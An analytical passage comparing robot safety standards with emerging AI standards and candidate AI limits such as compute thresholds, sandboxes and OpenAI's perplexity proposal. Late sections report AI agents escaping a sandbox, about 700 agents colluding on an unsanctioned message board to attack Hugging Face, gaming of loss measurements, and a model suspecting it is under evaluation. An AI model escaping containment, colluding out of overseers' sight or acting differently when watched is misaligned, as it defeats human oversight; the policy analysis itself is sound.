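European law also requires outside experts to review a standard before it can give a presumption of conformity. NSAI reports the results of 243 reviews between March 2024 and March 2025: 31 drafts complied, 14 complied conditionally and 198 did not. The reviewers evidently don't approve everything industry submits, although the figures don't separate dangerous gaps from drafting errors. Nelson Shea (2020), in *ISO TC299 WG3 Industrial robotics, Safety*, called keeping the presumption of conformity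 a "BIG challenge" for the new robot standard. The working group met to address the reviewer's comments and, according to NSAI, tried to minimize technical changes.

Germany has a further check in KAN, which says it has 17 members. Employers, trade unions and the state have five each, and DGUV and DIN have one each. The chair rotates among employers, unions and the state every two years, and employers and unions each have their own office in the secretariat. This gives German workers a much stronger voice than a single seat among 33. But KAN can only make recommendations, and it isn't independent of the insurers, whose association runs it with support from the federal labour ministry.

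KAN was willing to question the evidence, and paid Fraunhofer IFF to look for research published since 1945 on how much mechanical load the body can take. KAN (2014), published two years before ISO's limits, reported that the researchers surveyed 245 databases and assessed 1,036 papers, but found only 37 relevant to collaborative robots. KAN suggested two new categories below the usual grades of injury: one for harmless contact that causes no pain, and one for minor bruises and swelling that heal without treatment. It wanted standards to define such categories by the measured load on the body, not by pain, which is only an effect of that load. ISO/TS 15066 partly did this. Its tables give forces and pressures, but the committee still used pain to choose the pressures.

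Ontario checks individual installations instead of the text of the standard. Nelson Shea says that a professional engineer there must review the design of a robot cell, inspect it once it is in place and accept personal liability for approving it. She considers this stricter than the European system. Ontario's review protects workers from an integrator who misapplies a standard, but not from a wrong limit in the standard itself.

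### Who was thinly represented

The people a robot might hit had few representatives. ISO lists four outside organisations that work with its robot committee: a European robotics association, the International Federation of Robotics and two engineering bodies. None represents workers or insurers. Workers and insurers can take part through a national delegation, as the German insurers did, but this depends on how each country chooses its experts. More union members on the committee might have questioned a limit at which most people feel some pain, though we can only guess whether they would have changed it.

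Only ten countries were active in the committee in 2017: Canada, China, Denmark, France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Brazil wasn't among them, though it had adopted the 2011 edition by 2020.

Travel was an obstacle for small firms, because the working groups met three times a year, rotating among North America, Europe and Asia. An EU project offered to pay the travel costs of Europeans attending for the first time. According to the euRobotics newsletter that advertised the offer, only long-term engagement was worthwhile, but the offer didn't cover later trips.

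Firms that don't help write a standard still have to buy it. An online shop sold the Robotic Industries Association's *ANSI/RIA R15.06:2012* (2013) for €255.96 before tax. People who bought it from the RIA were due to receive several companion reports at no extra cost, according to ISHN's *Robot safety standards move forward*. An electronic copy of the 1999 edition, sold in 2004, was licensed to a single user, who was not allowed to copy it or share it on a network.

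An integrator can rarely rely on one standard alone. Matthias's overview of Part 2 of ISO 10218 lists ten others that may be needed, on subjects such as guards, emergency stops and safety distances. If each cost 179 Swiss francs, the price of ISO/TS 15066, the ten would cost 1,790 francs. That is little compared with the price of an arm, about $23,000, and the time needed to read and apply the standards probably costs more. But a workshop has to buy them before it can find out exactly what they require, and one that does a single installation can't spread the cost over many, as a large integrator can.

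Publicly funded guidance fills part of the gap. DGUV publishes the contact limits in a guidance sheet, and the EU-funded COVR project created a free online toolkit for cobot safety, according to CORDIS. These can help a small firm plan and test an installation, but a firm still needs the text of ISO 10218 to claim conformity with it.

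## How standards for general-purpose AI are being made, 2017 to 2026

Robot manufacturers mostly had one committee to follow, while AI companies deal with an international committee, a US government agency, a European committee that supports the EU's AI Act, and consortia that the companies run themselves. Most of the standards these bodies have finished cover how a firm organises its work on AI. Far fewer cover the safety of general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can do many different tasks and which other firms can build into their products.

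### The international committee

ISO and the IEC set up SC 42, their joint committee for AI, in 2017. In January 2019, its working group on trustworthiness was drafting three technical reports, on bias, the robustness of neural networks, and trustworthiness in general (Cihon, *Standards for AI Governance*, 2019). Technical reports give information and contain no requirements. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (Roberts and Ziosi, 2025), an Oxford paper based on interviews with 50 AI standards experts, reports that 45 countries participate in SC 42, 12 more than in the robot committee.

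SC 42's best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It describes a management system for AI, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to control its AI work. An auditor can certify the organisation against it. The certificate shows that a company has a procedure for assessing risks, but not how often a particular model gives dangerous answers. The equivalent for a collaborative robot would be certifying the integrator's procedures without measuring the force of the arm's contact.

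Management standards can spread widely and still have limited effects. Cihon's example is ISO 14001, the environmental management standard. By 2017, firms in 171 countries held more than 360,000 certificates, and some had paid over $100,000 per site. The standard brought better practices to many ordinary companies, but the larger environmental problems remained.

Cihon also explains why some standards spread more easily than others. Firms adopt Wi-Fi standards voluntarily because their devices need to connect to other devices. A pollution standard costs the polluter money and mostly benefits other people, so firms need pressure from a regulator, a customer or the public to adopt it. Cihon groups ISO's specification for collaborative robots with pollution standards, since following it helps firms meet their duties under safety law. Standards for AI safety also belong in this group.

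That push has been weak for most AI standards. Roberts and Ziosi found that some companies, including Anthropic, had begun to use ISO/IEC 42001, but their interviewees described this as an exception. In some industries a dominant buyer can make all its suppliers get certified. General-purpose models have customers in every industry, so few buyers have that power over their developers.

### Voluntary work in the United States

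In January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, published the AI Risk Management Framework. NIST has no authority over AI companies, and the framework is a voluntary guide. It divides the handling of AI risks into governing, mapping, measuring and managing them.

NIST has also tried to speed up the work of standards committees with "zero drafts". It collects comments on a preliminary text from a wide range of people, and a standards body can then use the text as a starting point. Roberts and Ziosi want standards bodies to use these drafts more. Some of the civil society groups they interviewed were sceptical, because commenting on a draft gives much less influence than full committee membership.

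NIST's unit for the most capable models began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. The Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. It has tested models under voluntary agreements with their developers. Britain and several other countries have similar institutes. According to Roberts and Ziosi, the guidance and tests that such institutes publish often function like standards, although no formal standards body has voted on them.

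### A European committee working to a deadline

In May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law, the European Commission asked CEN and Cenelec to write standards for it. The request covers ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. These standards support the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place, or that act as safety components in machines and other regulated products.

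The work went to JTC 21, a committee CEN and Cenelec founded in 2021. It missed its first deadline in April 2025 and an extended one in August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium and tracks the committee's work, calls it the largest and most inclusive that anyone in the field has seen, with hundreds of experts from 35 countries, in *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*.

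So many people need time to agree, but Smith also gives a reason for the delay that is specific to AI. The Commission had requested standards on some matters for which there was "no existing state of the art", so the experts had to work out good practice while writing it down. However, lateness alone is weak evidence that AI is unusually hard to standardise, because other European standards have also been very late. The revision of a cement standard has taken more than a decade, and the 2025 edition of the robot standard was late too.

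In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and Cenelec adopted exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*). A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then give final comments on each draft before it went to the public enquiry, in which all national members can comment and vote. If a draft passed the enquiry, the boards would skip the formal vote, and the committee would deal with the comments in the next version.

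ISO also skips the last vote when a draft needs no technical changes. The new treatment of comments departs further from ISO's practice, because ISO's working groups normally correct technical problems before publication, whereas JTC 21 could now publish the text first and correct it later. If the Commission missed a mistake and cited the standard, the mistake would have legal effect until it was corrected.

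CEN and Cenelec defended the package as temporary and said the enquiry was still open to everyone. Smith reported "heated debates" among the experts over working methods, participation rules and governance, and saw a conflict between meeting the date and reaching a broad consensus. The measures probably hurt the least powerful participants most. A small group now settles the wording before others see it, and a volunteer with a few hours a week has little chance of changing a nearly finished draft.

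### Who is in the room

In July 2025, before the package, the civil society group Corporate Europe Observatory complained about the process to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in the EU's institutions. The group argued that a few large companies dominated the work on AI standards and that the public could not find out whom the experts worked for. In May it had asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations, and in late August the Commission answered that it held no documents showing them.

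The European Commission told the Ombudsman that it monitors the drafting closely. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers, and about a dozen reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. But it said it had no power to interfere with a standard's technical content if the standard meets the legal requirements. On 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman (2026) closed the case without finding maladministration. Two days later, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) still called for more openness.

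The complaint about affiliations seems justified. The American robot standard of 1999 included a list of the organisations on its committee, so readers could count the manufacturers' seats. JTC 21's standards can have a much stronger legal effect, but even the Commission says it can't provide such a list for JTC 21.

Roberts and Ziosi heard similar complaints about SC 42 and other international committees. One interviewee said that large technology companies pay people to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. Some companies also place experts on several national committees, which gives them influence over more than one country's vote.

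The Commission will assess the AI standards with its own staff, mainly from its AI Office, whereas outside experts reviewed the robot standard. The AI Office also advises JTC 21 during drafting, which should prevent some late rejections but means officials will judge texts they helped to shape.

### One standard and a postponed law

JTC 21's first standard was EN 18286, on quality management for providers of AI systems. CEN and Cenelec adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) notes that the consumer organisation ANEC took part from the beginning. The other requested standards were still in development in October.

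EN 18286 covers some of the same ground as ISO/IEC 42001. The Commission wanted a new text because ISO/IEC 42001 differs in its goals and definitions from the quality management system that the AI Act requires. An organisation can use ISO/IEC 42001 to pursue objectives it sets for itself, whereas the Act requires a provider of a high-risk system to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore can't rely on it to show that it complies with the Act.

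The EU had already postponed the duties that EN 18286 was meant to support when the Commission cited the standard. The Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025, partly because standards were missing. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), six days before many of the duties would have applied. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, sixteen months later than planned, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, a year later.

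Peter Norwood of the campaign group Finance Watch told Euronews (2025) that the Commission's proposals would harm consumers. A biased model might refuse someone a loan without their knowledge. The main argument for the delay is that companies would otherwise have had to comply in August 2026 without any harmonised standards to rely on. They could still have complied in other ways. A Commission spokesman had pointed out a year earlier that the standards "are not mandatory" (Kroet, *EU Commission ready to step in if AI standards delayed*). But the EU postponed the duties, partly because a committee was late with the standards, so people affected by high-risk systems will wait longer for protection.

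### A separate code for general-purpose models

None of these European standards was written for general-purpose AI models. A company that uses a language model to rank job applicants may be providing a high-risk system, and the standards apply to that system. The model's developer has duties under a different chapter of the Act. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for those duties and instead referred developers to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice.

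Independent experts drafted the code for the Commission, which published it in July 2025. The table sets it beside the two management standards.

| Text | Who wrote it | What it covers | Effect under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | SC 42 | How any organisation manages its AI work | No presumption of conformity |
| EN 18286 (2026) | JTC 21 | Quality management at providers of AI systems | Presumption of conformity with the quality management duties for high-risk systems |
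| Code of Practice (2025) | Independent experts | Duties of developers of general-purpose models | A voluntary way to show compliance, without a presumption of conformity |

Part of the code deals with systemic risks, the large-scale dangers that the most capable models may pose. Much of that part is about how a company is organised. One commitment requires a developer to assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the management works. The developer must give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power, and must promote a "healthy risk culture".

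These phrases leave a lot open. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, covers only this commitment. It analyses the text's legal meaning, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries and adds a checklist for assigning the four responsibilities. A broad rule followed by detailed guidance is quicker to produce than a full standard, but developers had to wait fifteen months for this guidance.

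The duties for general-purpose models nevertheless became enforceable before those for high-risk systems. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported that the date was 2 August 2026. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). A regulator can evidently begin enforcing a law before a formal standard exists, though a company that follows the code has less legal certainty than one that follows a harmonised standard.

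### Consortia and assessors inside the laboratories

Much of the detailed technical work happens outside the formal committees. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, publishes technical reports on the safety of the most capable models. MLCommons, an engineering consortium, develops benchmarks (sets of test tasks with a scoring method) that measure a model's performance or safety.

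Consortia can work faster than ISO and more closely with the companies that build the models. But Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees complained that there were now too many competing documents, and a company can pick the one that suits it best. The Robotic Industries Association was a trade body too, but ANSI had to approve its standard, which required substantial agreement among the affected groups, including robot users. A consortium can publish its own guidance without meeting that requirement.

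In autumn 2026 two of the largest developers gave outsiders access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have much the same access as employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom supervisors station inside banks. Anthropic can't stop METR from publishing a report, but it can insist on narrow redactions.

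OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation examines an agreed subject and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

These assessors can see things that no outside committee can, such as how a company uses its models internally. But comparing them to bank examiners overstates their authority, because bank examiners have legal powers and the AI assessors depend on the company's agreement. The engineers who must approve robot cells in Ontario also have legal backing.

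The assessors also have few agreed criteria, much like robot integrators before ISO published its contact limits. Assessors can check companies against capability thresholds, but each company wrote its own.

### The robot committee's advantages

The robot committee wrote the rules for collaborative robots before many factories used such robots, so it did not always have settled practice to record. Its first force and power limits lasted only five years. But it could build on decades of experience with guards, emergency stops and reliable control systems, and laboratory experiments could answer the new question of how much force a body part can take.

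AI committees have similar experience to draw on for only some of their work. Companies have run quality management systems for decades, which may be why JTC 21 finished its standard for them first. Methods for reducing bias also exist for simple AI systems that sort people into categories. Roberts and Ziosi found much less agreement about language models, which have too many uses for anyone to check them all.

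The robot committee's 2016 specification was also provisional, and integrators could use it for nine years before most of it moved into the full standard. SC 42 has taken the same approach, for example with a technical specification on treating bias, though that document doesn't focus on language models.

JTC 21 had no such option for the AI Act, because only a full European standard can give a presumption of conformity. Its exceptional measures partly make up for this by letting it publish a version it already plans to revise. But that version can take full legal effect at once, whereas the robot specification took ten years to do so. For general-purpose models, the Code of Practice is the closest thing to a provisional document, and the AI Act lets developers rely on it until a harmonised standard is available. Unlike the robot specification, it didn't come from a committee that is also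 working on the full standard.

Another difference is who pays for the evidence. The German accident insurers funded the pain measurements and would have had to pay for injuries if the limits were too high. General-purpose AI has no funder in quite that position. AI companies support the consortia and do much of the safety research. The government institutes are more independent, since taxpayers fund them, but they don't pay compensation when a model causes harm.

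The EU's StandICT programme has given over €7 million to more than 900 European experts who work on standards for digital technology, or roughly €8,000 each. These grants help people attend meetings, but they are far too small to pay for experiments like those the insurers commissioned.

Robot manufacturers also had a stronger reason than AI companies to take part, because many customers hesitated to buy a robot that worked without a fence until there was a standard for it. AI companies found millions of customers before any standard existed. Cihon noted in 2019 that the leading AI laboratories were "conspicuously absent" from standards work. Six years later, Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees still described OpenAI and several other developers as largely absent. A committee without these companies may be less open to their influence, but it also lacks the people who know most about the newest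 models.

Speed is the most obvious difference. An ISO standard normally takes 18 to 36 months, according to Roberts and Ziosi. The first harmonised standard for the AI Act took 41 months from the Commission's request to the Official Journal. The robot standard was slower still, with fourteen years between its last two editions. That delay did less harm because a hand could withstand the same force in 2025 as in 2016, and a factory could use the same arm for many years. Developers update their models much more often, so a detailed test may be out of date before a committee has voted on it.

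ISO and the IEC have faster procedures, such as letting an outside organisation write a specification and submit it for approval. Roberts and Ziosi consider even these too slow for AI and warn that the reduced scrutiny makes it easier for companies to get the text they want. Wider participation can slow the work. Some interviewees said newcomers had reopened questions on which the committee had almost agreed.

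### When is it too early for a standard?

In 2019, Cihon advised getting involved in standards work early, because countries and companies might later have more at stake and find it harder to agree. Cihon recognised that nobody had yet tried to reach a consensus on safe procedures for advanced AI research. But standards bodies have long experience of settling technical disagreements, and Cihon thought they could help decide which research was mature enough to standardise. Experts might also develop some standards elsewhere before bringing them to an international body.

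Some of this has happened. Cihon recommended that the Partnership on AI, a group of companies and civil society organisations, become an official partner of the AI committees. By 2025, both it and MLCommons had become official partners.

Roberts and Ziosi are more cautious about what the committees should write. They distinguish "trailing-edge" issues, which experts understand fairly well, from "leading-edge" issues, where methods are still changing. They think ISO and similar bodies should keep to trailing-edge issues and set general rules for processes and management, while consortia and government institutes write the detailed specifications. For example, a standard might require a developer to test a model for certain dangers, and MLCommons might supply the current version of the test.

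Their case study, fairness in language models, shows how a precise rule can fail. Under the American four-fifths rule, a hiring process may be discriminatory if one group's selection rate is less than 80 per cent of the rate for the most successful group. If an employer interviews 50 of 100 male applicants and 35 of 100 female applicants, the women's rate is 70 per cent of the men's, and the process fails the test. One interviewee said that a standard based on this rule would be illegal to use in Britain. The rule also applies only to decisions that can be counted, such as invitations to an interview, and a chatbot's answer to an open question often contains no such decision.

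Fairness is a particularly difficult example, because people disagree about what it means as well as how to measure it. Roberts and Ziosi acknowledge that they can't generalise from it to every AI risk. Almost everyone would call it harmful for a model to help someone break into a computer, so committees may find it easier to agree on a test for that, though the test would still go out of date quickly.

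The 2016 robot specification doesn't fit Roberts and Ziosi's rule. It dealt with a leading-edge issue, gave detailed numbers and came from a traditional ISO committee, yet integrators could use it. Its numbers remained usable for years because they described the human body, which doesn't change when a manufacturer releases a new robot. A test for a general-purpose model has nothing so stable to rely on, so their advice makes more sense for AI than it would have for robots.

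Their division of labour would leave many of the most important details to consortia that AI companies help to fund. Government AI institutes could give standards bodies more independent measurements, but Roberts and Ziosi found that the links between the institutes and the standards bodies were still weak.

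## Whether AI can have an equivalent of force and speed limits

An integrator can use a gauge to check whether a robot presses on a trapped hand with more than 140 newtons. General-purpose AI has no agreed numerical limit like this, though there are several candidates. Senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic argued publicly about one of them in November and December 2026.

### What made the robot limits usable

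The robot limits worked because researchers knew roughly how force leads to harm, having pressed on volunteers until they felt pain. Anyone with the right gauge can also measure force, and the unit is the same everywhere. The human body changes so little that a measurement from 2014 is still useful in 2026. Finally, a controller can hold the arm below a set speed or force whatever the program commands.

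None of these conditions held perfectly. The pressure film gave doubtful readings, for example, and the specification defined clamping in two ways. But researchers could find these faults because the limits were specific enough to test.

### Training compute as a legal threshold

Some laws on advanced AI set thresholds based on the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplications. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on transparency about the safety of the most capable models, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ poses systemic risks.

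A developer can count its own operations fairly accurately, but outsiders usually have to guess, because companies keep the figure secret. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, one user pointed out that the figure covers the later stages of training too. Another replied that Anthropic's largest models may still have exceeded 10²⁶.

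McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. Better software lets developers reach the same capability with less compute, according to the research group Epoch AI. A fixed compute threshold therefore becomes more lenient over time, even if the law stays the same. A force limit would have the same problem if human hands became more fragile every year.

McCandlish said that relying on 10²⁶ had already left one serious incident outside the rules, in which OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵, although McCandlish expected this to affect Anthropic more than most developers. The investor David Sacks objected that a draft law with this threshold would eventually cover much smaller start-ups, as 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches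 Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Both could be right, because a threshold low enough to cover an efficient frontier model today may cover ordinary products in a few years, as computing gets cheaper.

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws based on the scale of training could miss other routes to capability. He thought that pretraining, the main route, might be reaching its limits. OpenAI's results in 2026 contradict that, but his warning about the laws still holds.

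There is also no known way to predict from a count of operations whether a model will cause harm, such as by helping someone build a weapon. This matters less if the compute threshold only determines which developers have extra duties, much as the limits for Class I robots only determine how reliable the controls must be.

### Dangerous capabilities and long tasks

Some companies' safety frameworks start from the harm, naming in advance a capability that would pose an intolerable risk without enough safeguards, such as the ability to help people with basic technical knowledge make and use biological weapons. In one test for such a capability, described by the Frontier Model Forum, novices simulate the main steps of an attack, some with access to the model and some without, and researchers measure how much the model raises their success rate.

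Like the pain studies, this uses volunteers to measure a step on the way to harm, but the result is harder to turn into a limit. Suppose 4 of 40 novices succeed without the model and 10 of 40 succeed with it. The increase is 15 percentage points. With groups this small, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −1 to 31 points, so the model might make no difference or might quadruple the success rate.

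A larger trial would narrow the range, but someone would still have to decide how big an increase is intolerable. The robot committee made a similar decision when it picked the 75th percentile of the pain thresholds. That decision then applied to every robot, whereas each new AI model needs a new trial, and an old model may need one when somebody gives it new tools.

Another candidate is METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours and a doubling time of about 3.6 months, mostly on software tasks.

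Hours are easy to understand, but they don't correspond to harm. A model might spend two days tidying a database and do no damage, or leak a password in a minute. Long tasks also tend to need more specialist knowledge than short ones, so the scale measures more than length. Any limit would also go out of date quickly. ISO normally allows 36 months to bring a project to its final vote, and ten doublings in that time would multiply the time horizon by about a thousand.

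### Limits on what an agent can reach

An AI agent is a model that uses software to carry out tasks, for example by running commands or sending emails. Its operator can restrict which files it opens, which websites it reaches and how much it spends. These restrictions are the closest match to a robot's safety functions, because separate software can enforce them whatever the model tries to do. For example, a payment system can block any payment over €100, regardless of how the model works internally.

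In *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, O'Shei (2026) argues for testing both this kind of boundary and agents' behavior in isolated environments. He writes that how well a model predicts text can't show what an agent will do "when handed an API key", a code that gives a program access to an online service.

Permission to send email is harder to grade than permission to spend money, because an email can contain anything from a meeting time to a firm's trade secrets.

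The restrictions can also fail. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped from a sandbox, an isolated computing environment (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). In the Hugging Face case, METR's investigation in August found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

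Robot engineers grade a safety function by how rarely it fails dangerously. This works reasonably well for faults such as worn relays and broken wires, which don't depend on the arm's task. But an AI agent pursuing a task may try one way around a sandbox after another until one works, so the sandbox's failure rate depends on the agent's skill. A sandbox that contained last year's model may therefore fail to contain a more capable one.

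### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed another measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Developers build a large language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text, or token, in an enormous collection of documents. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as solving problems and writing code, and training strengthens behaviour that scores well. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text after pretraining.

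To calculate it, a developer takes text that the model hasn't seen and notes the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next. For N tokens:

loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Lower is better for both measures. OpenAI publishes the loss, which it calls log-perplexity.

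Pachocki reported a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expected further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70. He suggested that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specified milestone.

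Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, included this idea in a broader OpenAI proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. It calls for limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards.

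Altman and Brockman wanted a limit even for an AI that shares human goals, because something "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). They called perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ". They also argued that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind. As Constantin points out, they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

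The published losses at least show how quickly pretraining has changed. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. METR's range for the speed-up is four to ten times, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), and other measures of capability did not speed up as much.

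OpenAI published results for only 13 models, tested on text from its own codebase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected the shape of the curve was an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubted this but noted that OpenAI admits the test set is small. Any laboratory can measure force, but outsiders cannot repeat a test on private code, so perplexity is not yet a comparable measure.

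### Anthropic's reply

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied to Pachocki's article in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own loss curve, called the article a valuable contribution and said he was eager to work on shared measures. But he saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss.

The most important limitation is that it leaves out reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared the losses OpenAI had published with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The table gives figures from Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026).

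| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the more capable model. Loss also tracked capability poorly among Anthropic's models, since Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. The scores are not exact, because the evaluations used different settings, but the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is hard to explain that way. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so a perplexity limit would have reflected very little of the change in between.

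Kaplan also objects that a company could make its loss look worse with almost no effort and without weakening the model (凤凰网科技, *Anthropic回应AI限速设想*, 2026). This kind of cheating is unusual because companies normally want high scores on tests. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. The model could still be very capable, but it gives any token containing a Z a probability of zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single Z in the test makes the loss infinite.

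An auditor would notice that, but a change in how the model divides text into tokens could be harder to judge, because a company may have good technical reasons for it. Suppose two equally good models read the same passage, and the log probabilities of the tokens add up to −900 for both. If one model divides the passage into 1,000 tokens, its loss per token is 0.90. If the other uses 800 longer tokens, its loss per token is 1.125. Dividing by the number of characters instead would solve this problem, but not all the others. Larsen and colleagues ask, for instance, what should count as gaming if a company trains its model to do something other than predict the next token. A robot manufacturer has less room for such tricks, because the force a gauge measures is close to the force the robot would exert on a person's hand.

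Kaplan also warned that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely than pretraining to make a model behave in ways people did not intend. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments (practice tasks with automatic scoring) and evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. If Kaplan is right, the limit could make models less safe even while their perplexity stayed within the rules.

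The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Pachocki had asked for limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and Kaplan's criticism is strongest against a limit on perplexity alone. Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki himself listed progress outside pretraining as a weakness. He also acknowledged that losses are hard to compare between companies, that they aren't tied to tests anyone can act on, and that nobody knows how low they can go.

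In its place, Kaplan would track a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the figures. Earlier in the year, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had suggested related measures, including the share of AI research that AI carries out. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) also thinks this share and the quality of monitoring deserve at least as much attention as performance.

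### Perplexity and the cap on watts

Perplexity resembles Japan's old 80-watt limit on the motors of unfenced robots, because both concern a property of the machine rather than its effect on people. A small motor can push very hard with suitable gearing, and a model with ordinary perplexity can become very capable with enough reinforcement learning.

An engineer can calculate a robot arm's force from the motor's power, its gearing and the arm's speed, but no formula leads from a model's loss of 0.76 to the ability to prove theorems. OpenAI matched capabilities to losses after building the models, and Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capability would appear at which loss.

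The Japanese rule also relaxed requirements when a number was low. Perplexity can't justify a similar exemption for AI models. Kaplan describes loss as "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound", so although a very good loss is a reason to examine a model closely, a mediocre one isn't evidence that the model is weak.

### When a model may recognise the test

A robot arm hits a gauge exactly as it would hit a hand under the same conditions because it can't tell when it is being tested, but a language model may be able to. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Such evaluations test whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

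The model may have considered the possibility without behaving differently because of it. If it were equally suspicious in real use, it might behave equally well there. But the tests can't show how it behaves when it isn't suspicious, because they contain so few examples. At this rate, the model would raise no suspicion in only about 40 of 1,000 runs. Even if it behaved perfectly in all 40, its true rate of misbehaviour in such cases could be as high as about 7 per cent. Those 40 runs might also be unusual in other ways.

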